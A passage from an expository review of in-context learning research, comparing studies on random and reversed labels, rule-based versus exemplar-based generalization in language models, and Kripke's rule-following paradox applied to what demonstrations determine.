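where x is the query and y a possible answer. The left side includes the information about which label goes with which input, and the right side leaves it out. Random labels test recognition because the pairing carries no information. Arbitrary labels test learning because the model can't have met the pairing before.

Pan and colleagues ran both tests on sixteen classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Even the smallest models showed recognition, with the smallest GPT-3 model scoring around 10 points above chance after eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Increasing model size or the number of demonstrations had little effect on accuracy with random labels, but raised accuracy with arbitrary labels. With sixteen arbitrarily labelled demonstrations, the largest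 GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with the correct labels.

The two abilities may interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that they compete during training, and that models did worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger.

Tests with arbitrary labels may measure less than the word "learning" suggests, because a model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones only has to work out which group is "foo". Pan and colleagues accept that a model might be linking the pattern to concepts from its training, which one could call an advanced form of recognition. This would fit the finding by Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues that models learn a labelling rule easily when it follows a distinction they already draw strongly.

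In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested models on a relationship they could not have seen in training. They took private messages between two of themselves and asked models to identify who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. A model may have learned the general task of identifying authors by style in training, but it could only have learned these two styles from the prompt.

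### Why the early results seemed to conflict

Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment, with models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine tasks. They measured both accuracy and the probability that a model gave to the right label. Random labels can affect this probability without changing accuracy. For example, if they lower the probability of the right label, "positive", from 0.95 to 0.6, the model still answers "positive".

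Random labels in the demonstrations made the models give the right label less probability in almost every case where correct labels had let them do better than guessing. The largest model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, got worse on all nine tasks. On film reviews, its average log likelihood fell by 0.51, so it typically gave the right label about 1.7 times as much probability when the demonstrations had correct labels. Most of the Falcon models lost little accuracy on the same reviews, even though they also gave the right labels less probability.

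They give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

- The earlier study did not measure probabilities.
- It used sixteen demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows with their number.
- Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
- On some tasks the models may have been close to guessing already, which leaves little accuracy to lose.

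These reasons largely reconcile the random-label results, but the disagreement about reversed labels is harder to settle. Wei and colleagues claimed that small models don't change their predictions, but Kossen and colleagues found that even small models often followed reversed labels better than chance. They also doubted that large models fully override their training. With more demonstrations, the models became less certain with reversed labels than with correct ones, and the gap levelled off instead of closing. Telling the models about the reversal helped at first, but made no difference once there were enough demonstrations.

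They take this to show that associations from training have a permanent effect, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The models' input length limited the number of demonstrations, so nobody knows what longer prompts would have done. A model can also give the answer the reversed labels require while being less certain of it. If it gives "negative" a probability of 0.7 for a glowing review, the demonstrations have determined its top answer, even if they haven't removed its tendency to say "positive".

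The order of the examples also mattered. Kossen and colleagues switched between the usual and the reversed labelling partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of examples of each, the models' predictions favoured the labelling nearer the query, which would not have happened if the models had weighted every example equally.

### The usual answer comes first

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied what happens inside a model when it follows false labels. They tested eleven models on fourteen classification datasets, with up to forty demonstrations. They consistently replaced each label with another, so that, for example, every "sport" became "animal". With forty demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with these labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels.

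On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular false label that matched the demonstrations. By forty demonstrations it did so about twice as often as at the start. A lower score alone could mean that the false labels had merely confused the model, but this pattern is what one would expect if it was picking up the relabelling.

Halawi and colleagues then extracted predictions partway through the network by applying the model's final step to the vectors from earlier layers. Up to a certain layer, correct and false demonstrations led to similar accuracy. After that layer, accuracy fell if the demonstrations were false. Removing GPT-J's later layers raised its accuracy with false labels from 37% to 48% and lowered its accuracy with correct labels by less than 2 points. The false answers came partly from attention heads in the later layers that attended to the labels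 of similar demonstrations and copied them. Removing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 39% on average.

Ye and colleagues point out that this resembles their finding on add-one sums, where the model first works out the usual answer and then changes it as the demonstrations suggest. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the early layers did no better than chance, presumably because there was no usual answer to work out.

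Halawi and colleagues call the final answer an error because, they say, the model "knows" the true label but goes on to imitate a false one. Wei and colleagues count the same behaviour as success at learning from the prompt. The two groups judge similar outputs by different standards, and neither experiment shows which, if any, is the model's own.

### Longer prompts and newer models

Small models still struggle with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations, and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. Its main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is not evidence for this, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

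With eight reversed demonstrations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the reversed label to 53% of film-review sentences. It had labeled about 90% correctly with no demonstrations, so the reversed labels changed many of its answers. On news topics, which had four possible labels, it chose the label the demonstrations called for only 21% of the time. Its accuracy on the film-review tasks fell by 5 to 10 points with one demonstration and by more than 40 with eight, so more demonstrations might have lowered it further. The prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicts the reversed demonstrations. The experiment therefore measured how far the labels could override both an instruction and the model's training.

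In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 with reversed labels on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point. The model did badly with demonstrations alone and much better after fine-tuning on the same kind of examples.

They found an even larger difference between prompting and fine-tuning on a task that involves no reversal. The model saw strings of twenty zeros and ones and had to output "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. With 300 demonstrations in the prompt, Gemma-2 got under 2% of the strings completely right. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples brought it to 100%. The examples contained enough information to learn the task, but the model could not use it from the prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the strings right with 100 demonstrations, so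 the limit differs between models, and Gemma-2's failure is weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports some evidence from a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Given film-review demonstrations with some wrong labels, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its longest reasoning when 75% of the labels were wrong. One might expect this, since such labels fit neither the usual rule nor its reverse. But the length of the reasoning doesn't show which rule the answers followed.

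### Does in-context learning count as learning?

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, approached the question with a formal definition and a very large experiment. The definition adapts "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard framework in computer science. Let c be the unknown function that gives the right label for each input, and let f be the learner. After seeing examples drawn from a distribution P, the learner must satisfy

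Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for a set E of new cases drawn from any distribution Q over the same inputs. Here error(f, E) is the share of the new cases that f gets wrong, and ε and δ are tolerances below one half. In words, the learner will probably be mostly right, even if the new cases are of a different mix from the examples.

The definition doesn't restrict how the learner works, so a model with fixed weights, together with an instruction and some demonstrations, can be a candidate for f. In-context learning fits the definition in this sense, but whether a given model satisfies the inequality for a given task is an empirical question. De Wynter's requirement is also stricter than the usual framework, where new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, so a model could fail it and still count as having learned in the usual framework.

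De Wynter argues that the instruction's share of influence on the answer shrinks towards nothing as demonstrations accumulate, if the parts of the prompt are treated as separate pieces of evidence. The instruction and each demonstration then contribute one factor each to the probability of an answer.

The experiment tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, with 1.89 million predictions per model. The nine tasks used artificial data so that the models would have to rely on the prompt. The tasks included judging whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a route leads out of a maze. Prompts had between 0 and 100 demonstrations.

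As demonstrations were added, accuracy rose, usually peaking at 50 or 100, and the differences between models shrank. Replacing the instruction with random words greatly reduced accuracy when there were few demonstrations, but with enough of them accuracy came close to that of normal prompts. The argument about the instruction's shrinking share predicts this. Reordering the demonstrations made little difference.

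Some of this improvement probably came from learning how to format answers rather than learning the rule, much as Min and colleagues had suggested. Any output in the wrong format counted as an error. With two demonstrations and no instruction, the models averaged 16% on the even-zeros task, where random guessing would give 50%, so most of their errors must have been in format. GPT-4o even did better on average when every demonstration was labeled "no", although such a prompt gives no contrast from which to work out the rule.

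Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. The best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 63% for checking a route out of a maze, although the same simple type of machine can do both. A small neural network trained on the even-zeros task reached 95%, compared with 80% for the language models at their best.

To test the "any distribution" part of the definition, de Wynter made the test cases differ from the demonstrations in four stages, with the difference growing at each stage. Accuracy fell by about 0.4 points per stage when the prompt contained only examples, and by 1.4 points when it also asked the model to reason step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o lost 2.7 points per stage, or about 11 over the whole range. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one, because it relies on statistical regularities in the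 prompt. The unevenness between tasks supports this conclusion better than the average losses, which seem modest for so strong a claim. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but to show the same weaknesses.

### When the demonstrations decide the answer

Demonstrations can do anything from identifying a familiar task to supplying a mapping that is new to the model. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that they mainly direct a model to the parts of its training it should extrapolate from. This account fits prompts that work about as well with random labels. But it does not fully account for the private messages, where the model had to learn the relation between style and author from the prompt itself.

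Demonstrations are more likely to determine a model's answer when they are numerous and consistent, when the model is large, and when their labels don't contradict a strong association or an instruction. Researchers can test whether they do by changing the labels systematically and seeing whether the answers change to match.

The add-one prompt is already such a check, because its answers differ from ordinary addition in a consistent way. By this check, the demonstrations determined the answers of the better models that Ye and colleagues tested, but only some of Gemma-2's answers when it had few demonstrations. Even if the demonstrations determined every answer, that would show only that they cause the answers, which could also be true of a system that does nothing but predict the next token.

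## Whether models generalize by rule or by resemblance

Even when the demonstrations determine a model's answer to a new case, the model can reach it in more than one way. Suppose the prompt about sums also contained "8 + 2 = 11". A model could then answer 12 to "8 + 3" by adding 8, 3 and 1, or by taking the answer to "8 + 2" and raising it by one. Psychologists call the first method rule-based generalization, which applies a general criterion to the new case, and the second exemplar-based generalization, which relies on the new case's overall similarity to the examples seen. Both methods give 12 here, so distinguishing them requires cases where they give different answers.

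### A test with one combination left out

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, built such a test on the model of experiments in psychology. Each object has two features, and only one of them determines its label. The learner sees three of the four combinations and then has to label the fourth. They call this design partial exposure. With colours, shapes and invented labels, it looks like this:

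| | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | hib | hib |
| Blue | fep | not shown |

Colour alone accounts for all three labels, and shape does not, because one square is "hib" and the other is "fep". A learner that looks for the simplest criterion therefore calls the blue triangle "fep". A learner that goes by overall similarity should give the two labels about equally often, because the blue triangle shares its colour with the blue square, which is "fep", its shape with the red triangle, which is "hib", and nothing with the red square.

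Without the red square, colour and shape predict the labels equally well, so a rule-based learner has no reason to prefer either. With it, only colour predicts all the labels correctly. The red square doesn't affect an exemplar-based learner, because it shares no feature with the query. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two kinds of learner by comparing answers with and without the red square, which also corrects for any general preference for colours over shapes. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, people typically give the rule-based answer on this test, whereas the standard neural networks they trained leaned towards similarity.

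"Rule-based" here means only that the answer depends on as few features as possible. This is a matter of degree, since a learner can use more or fewer features. A learner that compared the blue triangle with the earlier objects by colour alone would also answer "fep" every time, so the test can show which features an answer depends on but not that the learner represents a rule.

### Learning from weights and learning from context

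Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave this test to small transformers in two ways. In one version, the three combinations appeared in the training data with fixed labels, so the network had to store the labels in its weights. In the other, the researchers first trained the network to learn from examples in a sequence, with new classes and labels each time, and then presented the three combinations only in the context. The objects were lists of numbers, built so that neither feature was easier to learn.

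The networks always gave the rule-based answer when the labels were in the weights, but when the labels were in the context, the networks split their answers evenly between the two candidates, as an exemplar-based learner would. The sequences also contained a third label, so random guessing would not have produced this split. The earlier training had not favoured similarity either, because both strategies would have worked on it.

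Chan and colleagues then gave the test in words to a language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text. The prompt stated the labels of the three objects six times each, in random order, and asked about the fourth. The model tended to classify by colour even when the prompt left out the red square, and did so more often when the prompt included it. When the researchers relabelled the red square so that shape became the criterion, the model classified by shape more often than before. Its answers were therefore partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion weights was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion was effectively exemplar-based.

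Size alone does not seem to explain this trend. Adding layers, attention heads or classes did not make the small synthetic networks more rule-based. But the networks did give rule-based answers on new sequences after training on partial-exposure sequences in which the correct answer always followed the rule. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language, which combines words in regular ways, also pushes large models toward rules.

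That explanation goes beyond the experiment, which trained the network on the same kind of sequence it was tested on. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn the habit, but not that it learns it from ordinary text. The result for the 70-billion-parameter model matters more for the question of rules, because it shows that training on next-token prediction can produce a model that generalizes from a prompt in a partly rule-based way. This result also fits the Bayesian account, in which the red square would be evidence against "shape decides" and would make "colour decides" more probable.

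### Help from nearby examples

Other experiments found that larger models rely heavily on resemblance. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) asked models to work out how one list of digits turns into another. Under one rule, [A, B, C] becomes [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. A model that has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] needs only a small adjustment to get this right. The researchers defined the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position, which is 1 here.

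They then varied how close the demonstrations were to the query. With five demonstrations and lists of five numbers, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Demonstrations | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 66% |
| Every number within 1 of the query's | 84% |
| Some numbers within 1, but not all | 69% |
| No number within 1 | 49% |

Close demonstrations also gave the highest scores, and distant ones the lowest, when the researchers used three or eight demonstrations or presented the same rules as word problems, code or strings of letters. The benefit was local. When GPT-4o answered a query correctly, it could get over 90% of the closest neighbouring queries right, but in some tests only about half of the queries across the whole range. Models also did worse when the demonstrations were in one format and the query in another, even though the rule was the same.

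Li and colleagues conclude that language models are poor rule-based reasoners and good "neighbor-based" ones. They base this on the results in the table and on a comparison with how well models state the rule. The table supports the claim about neighbours better than the one about rules. Even with no close demonstrations, GPT-4o got 49% of the lists exactly right. It would be very unlikely to do that by guessing, so it must have been using something more general than the nearest example.

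Close demonstrations would also help a model that applied the wrong rule. From [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7], a model might infer that the first two numbers become B + 7. That rule gives the right answer for [3, 4, 7] and every other list ending in 7, but fails on the rest. A model that succeeds only on lists close to the examples may therefore be applying a mistaken rule or no rule at all.

### Rules that compare objects

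Overall similarity is of little use for some rules. If "wudsy" means "the only blue object in the set", the same small blue circle can be wudsy in one set but not in another. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested ten language models on 112 rules from an earlier experiment, in which people saw up to five objects at a time, picked out the wudsy ones and then learned the correct answer. The models got the same sets as text, with the correct labels of all earlier sets in the prompt.

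Thirty-four of the rules depend only on an object's own features, as in "blue or small, but not both". On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 got 98.7% right under these rules, Google's Gemma 7B got 96.9% and people averaged 93.2%. The other 78 rules involve comparing an object with the rest of its set. Under those rules, GPT-4 got 73.7% right, Gemma 78.4% and people 79.2%.

The scores on the harder rules are less impressive than they look, because GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, got 70.9% on a shortened version. A model can evidently score that high without learning most of the rules. When asked to state its rule, GPT-4 mostly combined features of earlier wudsy objects, which is close to judging by resemblance. The good results on the simpler rules are better evidence of rule-based generalization, although a complicated measure of similarity might produce them too.

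Loo and colleagues also compared the order in which models and people make mistakes. They fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers and then tested it on new lists of objects. Its probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the best existing model of the task, a Bayesian program that searches through logical rules. The fit was just as good on 20 rules they had left out of the fine-tuning. It was poor on rules about the majority or minority colour, which shared no logical components with the others.

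Matching people's answers, however, differs from learning the rules. A version of Gemma fine-tuned on the correct labels got 92.7% of the objects right but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the close fit shows what researchers can train a model to do rather than how an unaltered model learns from its prompt.

### Prompts that already break a rule

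A system that has learned two separate rules should be able to follow one after the other has been broken. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small networks trained from scratch on artificial languages. In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first, as in "aabb". The prompt "bbaab" breaks the rule about order, and no continuation can repair it. But a network can still make the numbers equal by adding one "a". The paper calls this rule extrapolation.

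No string in the training data starts with "b", so the network has no similar string to imitate as a whole. The training objective doesn't favour any particular continuation either. *Position* (2024) explains that two networks can predict the training language equally well, even perfectly, and still complete such prompts differently, because prompts that never occur in training don't affect the penalty. How a network completes them depends on its own tendencies.

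The researchers measured how often the completed string obeyed the unbroken rule. Their results for transformers and for LSTMs, the older type of network, were:

| Strings in the language | Unbroken rule | Transformer | LSTM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then b's | equal numbers | 66% | 38% | 15% |
| a's, then b's, then c's | equal numbers | 19% | 7% | 0.3% |
| nested round and square brackets | square brackets match | 98% | 54% | 13% |
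| anything starting with b | even number of a's | 45% | 86% | 50% |
| b's, then a's | even number of a's | 7% | 100% | 50% |

The transformer's low scores on even numbers are weak evidence about extrapolation because it had not learned the rule. On ordinary prompts in the same two languages, it obeyed the rule only 39% and 16% of the time. In the other three languages, it followed one rule far more often than chance after the other had been broken. This resembles the evidence Pylyshyn mentioned for separate rules inside a system.

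Mészáros and colleagues connect this behaviour with a preference for simplicity. Their transformer first learned to put a's before b's and only later to match the number of each, which they consider the more complex rule. They describe an ideal predictor that gives each possible explanation of the training data a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Given a prompt unlike anything in training, this predictor would mostly follow the simplest explanations that fit the training data. No computer could run it exactly, so it serves only as a standard for comparison. The networks had also learned their rules in training, and the prompt only tested how far those rules extended.

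### Holes in learned arithmetic

Arithmetic provides some of the clearest evidence of generalizing by resemblance. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they chose the test sums at random, the model got all of them right. They then removed from the training data the block of 441 sums in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60, less than 5% of the total. Addition follows the same rule inside this block as outside it, but the model did well only near the block's edges, and its accuracy fell sharply towards the middle. A block half as wide caused no such drop, presumably because every sum in it was close to a training example.

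Teaching the model to write out its working digit by digit changed which sums it got wrong. It could now do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that no training example contained. It could recombine steps it had seen but couldn't work out a new one.

This experiment tested learning in the weights, so it does not show that a model treats examples in its prompt the same way. It may not, since the transformers that Chan and colleagues studied generalized differently from examples in the prompt than from information stored in the weights. Chan and colleagues also found learning in the weights to be rule-based, which could be compatible with this experiment because their rule allowed the network to ignore one feature, whereas a sum depends on both numbers. A network could be good at finding the feature that matters and still be bad at extending a calculation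 across a gap.

The warning that perfect scores on randomly chosen cases can hide a reliance on similar examples does carry over to prompts. For the add-one rule, this risk seems small. If the numbers are drawn evenly from 0 to 999, fewer than one query in 200 will have both numbers within ten of the corresponding numbers in any one of eight demonstrations. A model that gets nearly all such sums right can't be relying on close demonstrations. It might still rely on similar sums from its training to work out 8 + 3, and then apply the "+ 1" from the prompt.

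The result is less clear for pretrained models. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to add in base 9, no clear hole appeared in the missing block. When they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, the hole came back. The model's more general skill apparently depended on familiar notation.

They also ran one experiment on learning from a prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples of adding three-digit numbers in base 9, five of them random and five that differed from the query in a single digit. They estimated how much each example contributed by removing the examples in various combinations. The similar examples contributed more than the random ones in all 14 sums they tested.

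Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was finding shortcuts in similar cases instead of extracting a rule. The evidence is limited, partly because they chose sums where the examples had helped a lot. The similar examples also contained most of the digit-by-digit steps the query needed, so even a pupil who understood column addition but didn't know the digit sums in base 9 would find them more useful than other examples.

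### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that models still have trouble finding a rule in examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on altered arithmetic, like that in the prompt about sums. Most of the models did better when given the rule without examples than when given 512 examples without the rule. They had difficulty working out the rule. They weren't dismissing the altered examples as errors, because they behaved differently when the examples followed no consistent rule.

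*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models also sometimes go wrong by copying steps from a worked example that only looks like the question. In its illustration, the example and the question both involve the digits 1 to 8, and the model carries over the idea of two groups that each add up to about 18. The illustration is weaker than it seems, because the question is about divisibility by 22 and does require two sums of 18 if each digit appears once, so the model may have reached a correct intermediate result for a bad reason.

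*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters on 100 or 200 labelled cases, enough to determine the underlying concept uniquely. The models often predicted new labels accurately, but the concepts they stated tended to include irrelevant features. In the terms of the partial-exposure test, this leans towards exemplar-based generalization. Letting the models reason first did not reliably help, but training them to state concepts did, and the improvement carried over to concepts that combined features in other ways.

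Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, studied how models combine examples with a description of the task. The task was to predict a number from several inputs by means of an unknown linear formula, and the description gave approximate values for the formula's coefficients. The researchers calculated how many demonstrations such a description is worth to an ideal Bayesian predictor. If there are d coefficients and the description leaves each with a variance of 1/c, the answer is roughly

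c + d + 1

when the predictor knows little beforehand and has seen no demonstrations. With five coefficients and c = 100, a description is worth about 106 demonstrations.

Without reasoning, all the language models made far less use of very precise descriptions than the ideal predictor did. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal predictor's error. The three models tested with sometimes irrelevant descriptions also relied less on a description when the demonstrations contradicted it. Matching a query to its nearest example would not produce these results, because the predictor has to estimate one formula that applies to every query. But a model that reasons in writing may be carrying out a statistical method it knows from training, so this is not a direct test of rule against resemblance.

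### People also go by resemblance

One reply to the evidence that models generalize by resemblance is that people do too. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes experiments that gave people a perfectly reliable rule for sorting objects and some examples. Their answers to new cases still depended partly on similarity to the examples, even when this caused errors. Experience doesn't necessarily remove this tendency. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) discusses a study in which people's choices fit an exemplar-based account better as they went on. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) suggests that inference over logical rules may not fully explain how people did on the task that Loo and colleagues later gave to models.

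The participants in the sorting experiments seem to have been following their rule even though they relied partly on examples. They knew the rule and were trying to apply it, but a misleading example sometimes interfered. A model could likewise follow a rule imperfectly, with similar demonstrations leading it to some wrong answers. The findings of Li and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues therefore do not exclude rule-following.

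The comparison with people doesn't establish that models follow rules, either. The experimenters had told the participants the rule, so they had a reason to call a wrong answer a slip regardless of the pattern of answers. A model that gets only demonstrations hasn't been told the rule, so the evidence that a rule guides it has to come from somewhere else. The shift in the 70-billion-parameter model's answers after the red square is such evidence, and so is the separable "+ 1" inside Gemma-2, but high accuracy close to the demonstrations is not.

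Following a rule and generalizing by resemblance also differ in what makes an answer wrong. Someone who has accepted the colour rule but calls the blue triangle "hib" because it resembles the red one is wrong by a standard they accepted. If a model goes only by overall similarity, "hib" is one of the two answers that its way of generalizing allows, and it is wrong only by the standard of whoever chose the rule.

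## Which rule a finite set of examples fixes

The demonstrations "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20" fit the rule "add the two numbers, then add one", but they also fit infinitely many rules that give different answers to other sums. Even a learner that generalizes strictly by rule must adopt one of these, and the demonstrations alone do not determine which. Philosophers have raised the same problem about a person who has learned to add.

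### Plus and quus

In section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described the paradox that a rule cannot determine what to do, because one can interpret any action as according with it. Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

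- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

In Kripke's example, someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57. Her past sums fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If she meant quus by "+", she should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, 125 is also the right answer given what she means by "+" only if she means addition, which the sceptic disputes.

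The speaker may cite any fact about her past behaviour or her mind, and the sceptic grants her a perfect memory. The fact must make it true that she meant plus and not quus, and must show why she is justified in answering 125. Suppose she says she learned a general method of counting out both numbers and then counting the total. The sceptic can ask what she meant by "count", since her past counting also fits a deviant meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke rejects several other candidates, including her dispositions, a distinctive experience of meaning plus, and a machine that embodies addition. The sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that she meant plus, and that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and tries to avoid it by appealing to the agreement of a community.

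### A rival to the add-one rule

The add-one rule has a rival of the same kind. This "bent rule" gives the sum of the two numbers plus one if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Sum | Add-one rule | Bent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 + 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 + 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 68 + 57 | 126 | 5 |

Both rules give 12 for the original query, so the answer 12 is no evidence for one over the other. In the Bayesian account, a demonstration changes the odds between two rules only if its probability differs under them. Every demonstration with numbers below 57 has the same probability under both rules, so the odds stay at their prior value however many are added.

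At the error rates used earlier, the demonstration "60 + 2 = 63" would multiply the odds in favour of add-one over the bent rule by 990. But it would not count against a rule that bends at 61 instead of 57. However large the numbers in a prompt are, some rule agrees with add-one up to the largest of them and bends after that.

Kripke's sceptic asks what the woman meant in her own past sums, whereas the demonstrations in a prompt are usually written by a user, not the model. One could therefore take the user's intention as the standard and say that 126 is right because the user had the add-one rule in mind. The sceptic could then ask what makes this an intention to add one rather than to follow the bent rule.

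The question of which rule a model will extend to new cases is easily confused with the question of what makes that extension correct. Researchers can investigate the first by giving the model "68 + 57 =" and looking at the answer. *Kripkenstein's Monster* describes a similar step in Kripke's argument, from how a speaker knows what she means to what makes it the case that she means it. If the model answers 5, it may have applied the add-one rule wrongly or the bent rule correctly, and the output is the same either way.

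### Prompts that fit two rules

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) uses the term "task ambiguity" for examples that do not uniquely identify the task a user intends. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested how two versions of GPT-3, the original davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, resolve this ambiguity. They wrote prompts with sixteen demonstrations that either of two features explained equally well. In one set, every review labelled 1 was a positive review of a film and every review labelled 0 was a negative review of a restaurant. The researchers then asked about cases where the features disagree, such as a positive review of a restaurant.

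| Feature counted in the scores | Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | Final punctuation mark | 98% | 99% |
| Positive or negative review | Film or restaurant | 56% | 92% |
| One sentence follows from another | Type of text | 12% | 66% |
| Answer to a question is yes or no | Question's verb ("is" or "do") | 40% | 80% |

Each score is the share of answers based on the feature in the first column. In the third row, the two models mostly extended the same kind of demonstrations in opposite ways. Something in the models, probably a result of their training, must therefore have decided between the rules.

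Si and colleagues also replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that only the rival feature explained. With films and restaurants, text-davinci-002 switched to the rival 99% of the time. With punctuation, it still went by sentiment in 98% of its answers, although eight of the sixteen demonstrations now contradicted that rule. A Bayesian account would have to give the punctuation rule an extremely low prior. A more mundane explanation is that the model had trouble detecting punctuation, so it couldn't use the punctuation rule even though that rule fit every demonstration. Si and colleagues similarly suspect that models find it hard to recognize overlap in wording.

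Models also assign some probability to rules they don't follow. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, showed models a list of possible rules and a number sequence, such as 7, 11, 15, and asked for the next number. The rule 4x + 3 continues this sequence with 19, but another rule on the list continues it with 15. On ambiguous sequences, text-davinci-003 almost always ranked the other permissible continuations above every wrong one, which is what one would expect if the model averages over rules. The list in the prompt made this ranking easier, and none of the rules on it was as odd as the bent rule.

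### Does simplicity pick out the rule?

One could reply to the sceptic that the add-one rule is simpler because it has no threshold and no special answer. For an ideal predictor that gives each explanation a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program in bits, a rule whose program is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable. Demonstrations below 57 would not change that ratio, so the predictor would answer 126.

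Real models show this preference in some tests. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of zeros and ones with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first digit, or take the majority of three other digits. On queries where the rules gave different labels, GPT-4 followed the simpler rule. When the demonstrations fitted only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often.

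They studied the cause in small transformers trained on two kinds of random sequence. In an order-1 sequence, the next symbol depends only on the last symbol, and in an order-3 sequence it depends on the last three. Any order-1 process is also a special case of an order-3 process, but the networks treated order-1 sequences as order 1. For a long sequence X of T symbols, Bayesian theory gives

log P(X | order s) ≈ (log probability of X under the best-fitting process of order s) − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) log T

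where V is the number of different symbols. The last term is a penalty for flexibility, because Vˢ(V − 1) is the number of probabilities that one can adjust. With three symbols, an order-1 process has 6 of them and an order-3 process has 54. When both fit equally well, the less flexible kind wins.

This mechanism does little to favor add-one over the bent rule. If every threshold from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely at the start, the demonstrations "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20" rule out only thresholds up to 12, so the family of bent rules keeps almost 99% of its probability. Demonstrations with larger numbers would rule out more of the family, but the rules that bend beyond the largest number shown predict the demonstrations exactly as well as add-one does. Any preference for add-one over those rules must therefore already be in the prior.

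A transformer's design does not by itself explain the preference for simple rules, since the networks that Deora and colleagues trained only on order-3 sequences did not treat order-1 sequences as order 1. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) trace the preference to the training objective. They show that the next-token prediction loss is equivalent to the length of a compressed version of the data, and that reducing it means jointly reducing the errors and the complexity of whatever the model learns from context. On this account, training on next-token prediction produces the preference for simple rules, so the preference is not evidence that the model follows any standard beyond prediction.

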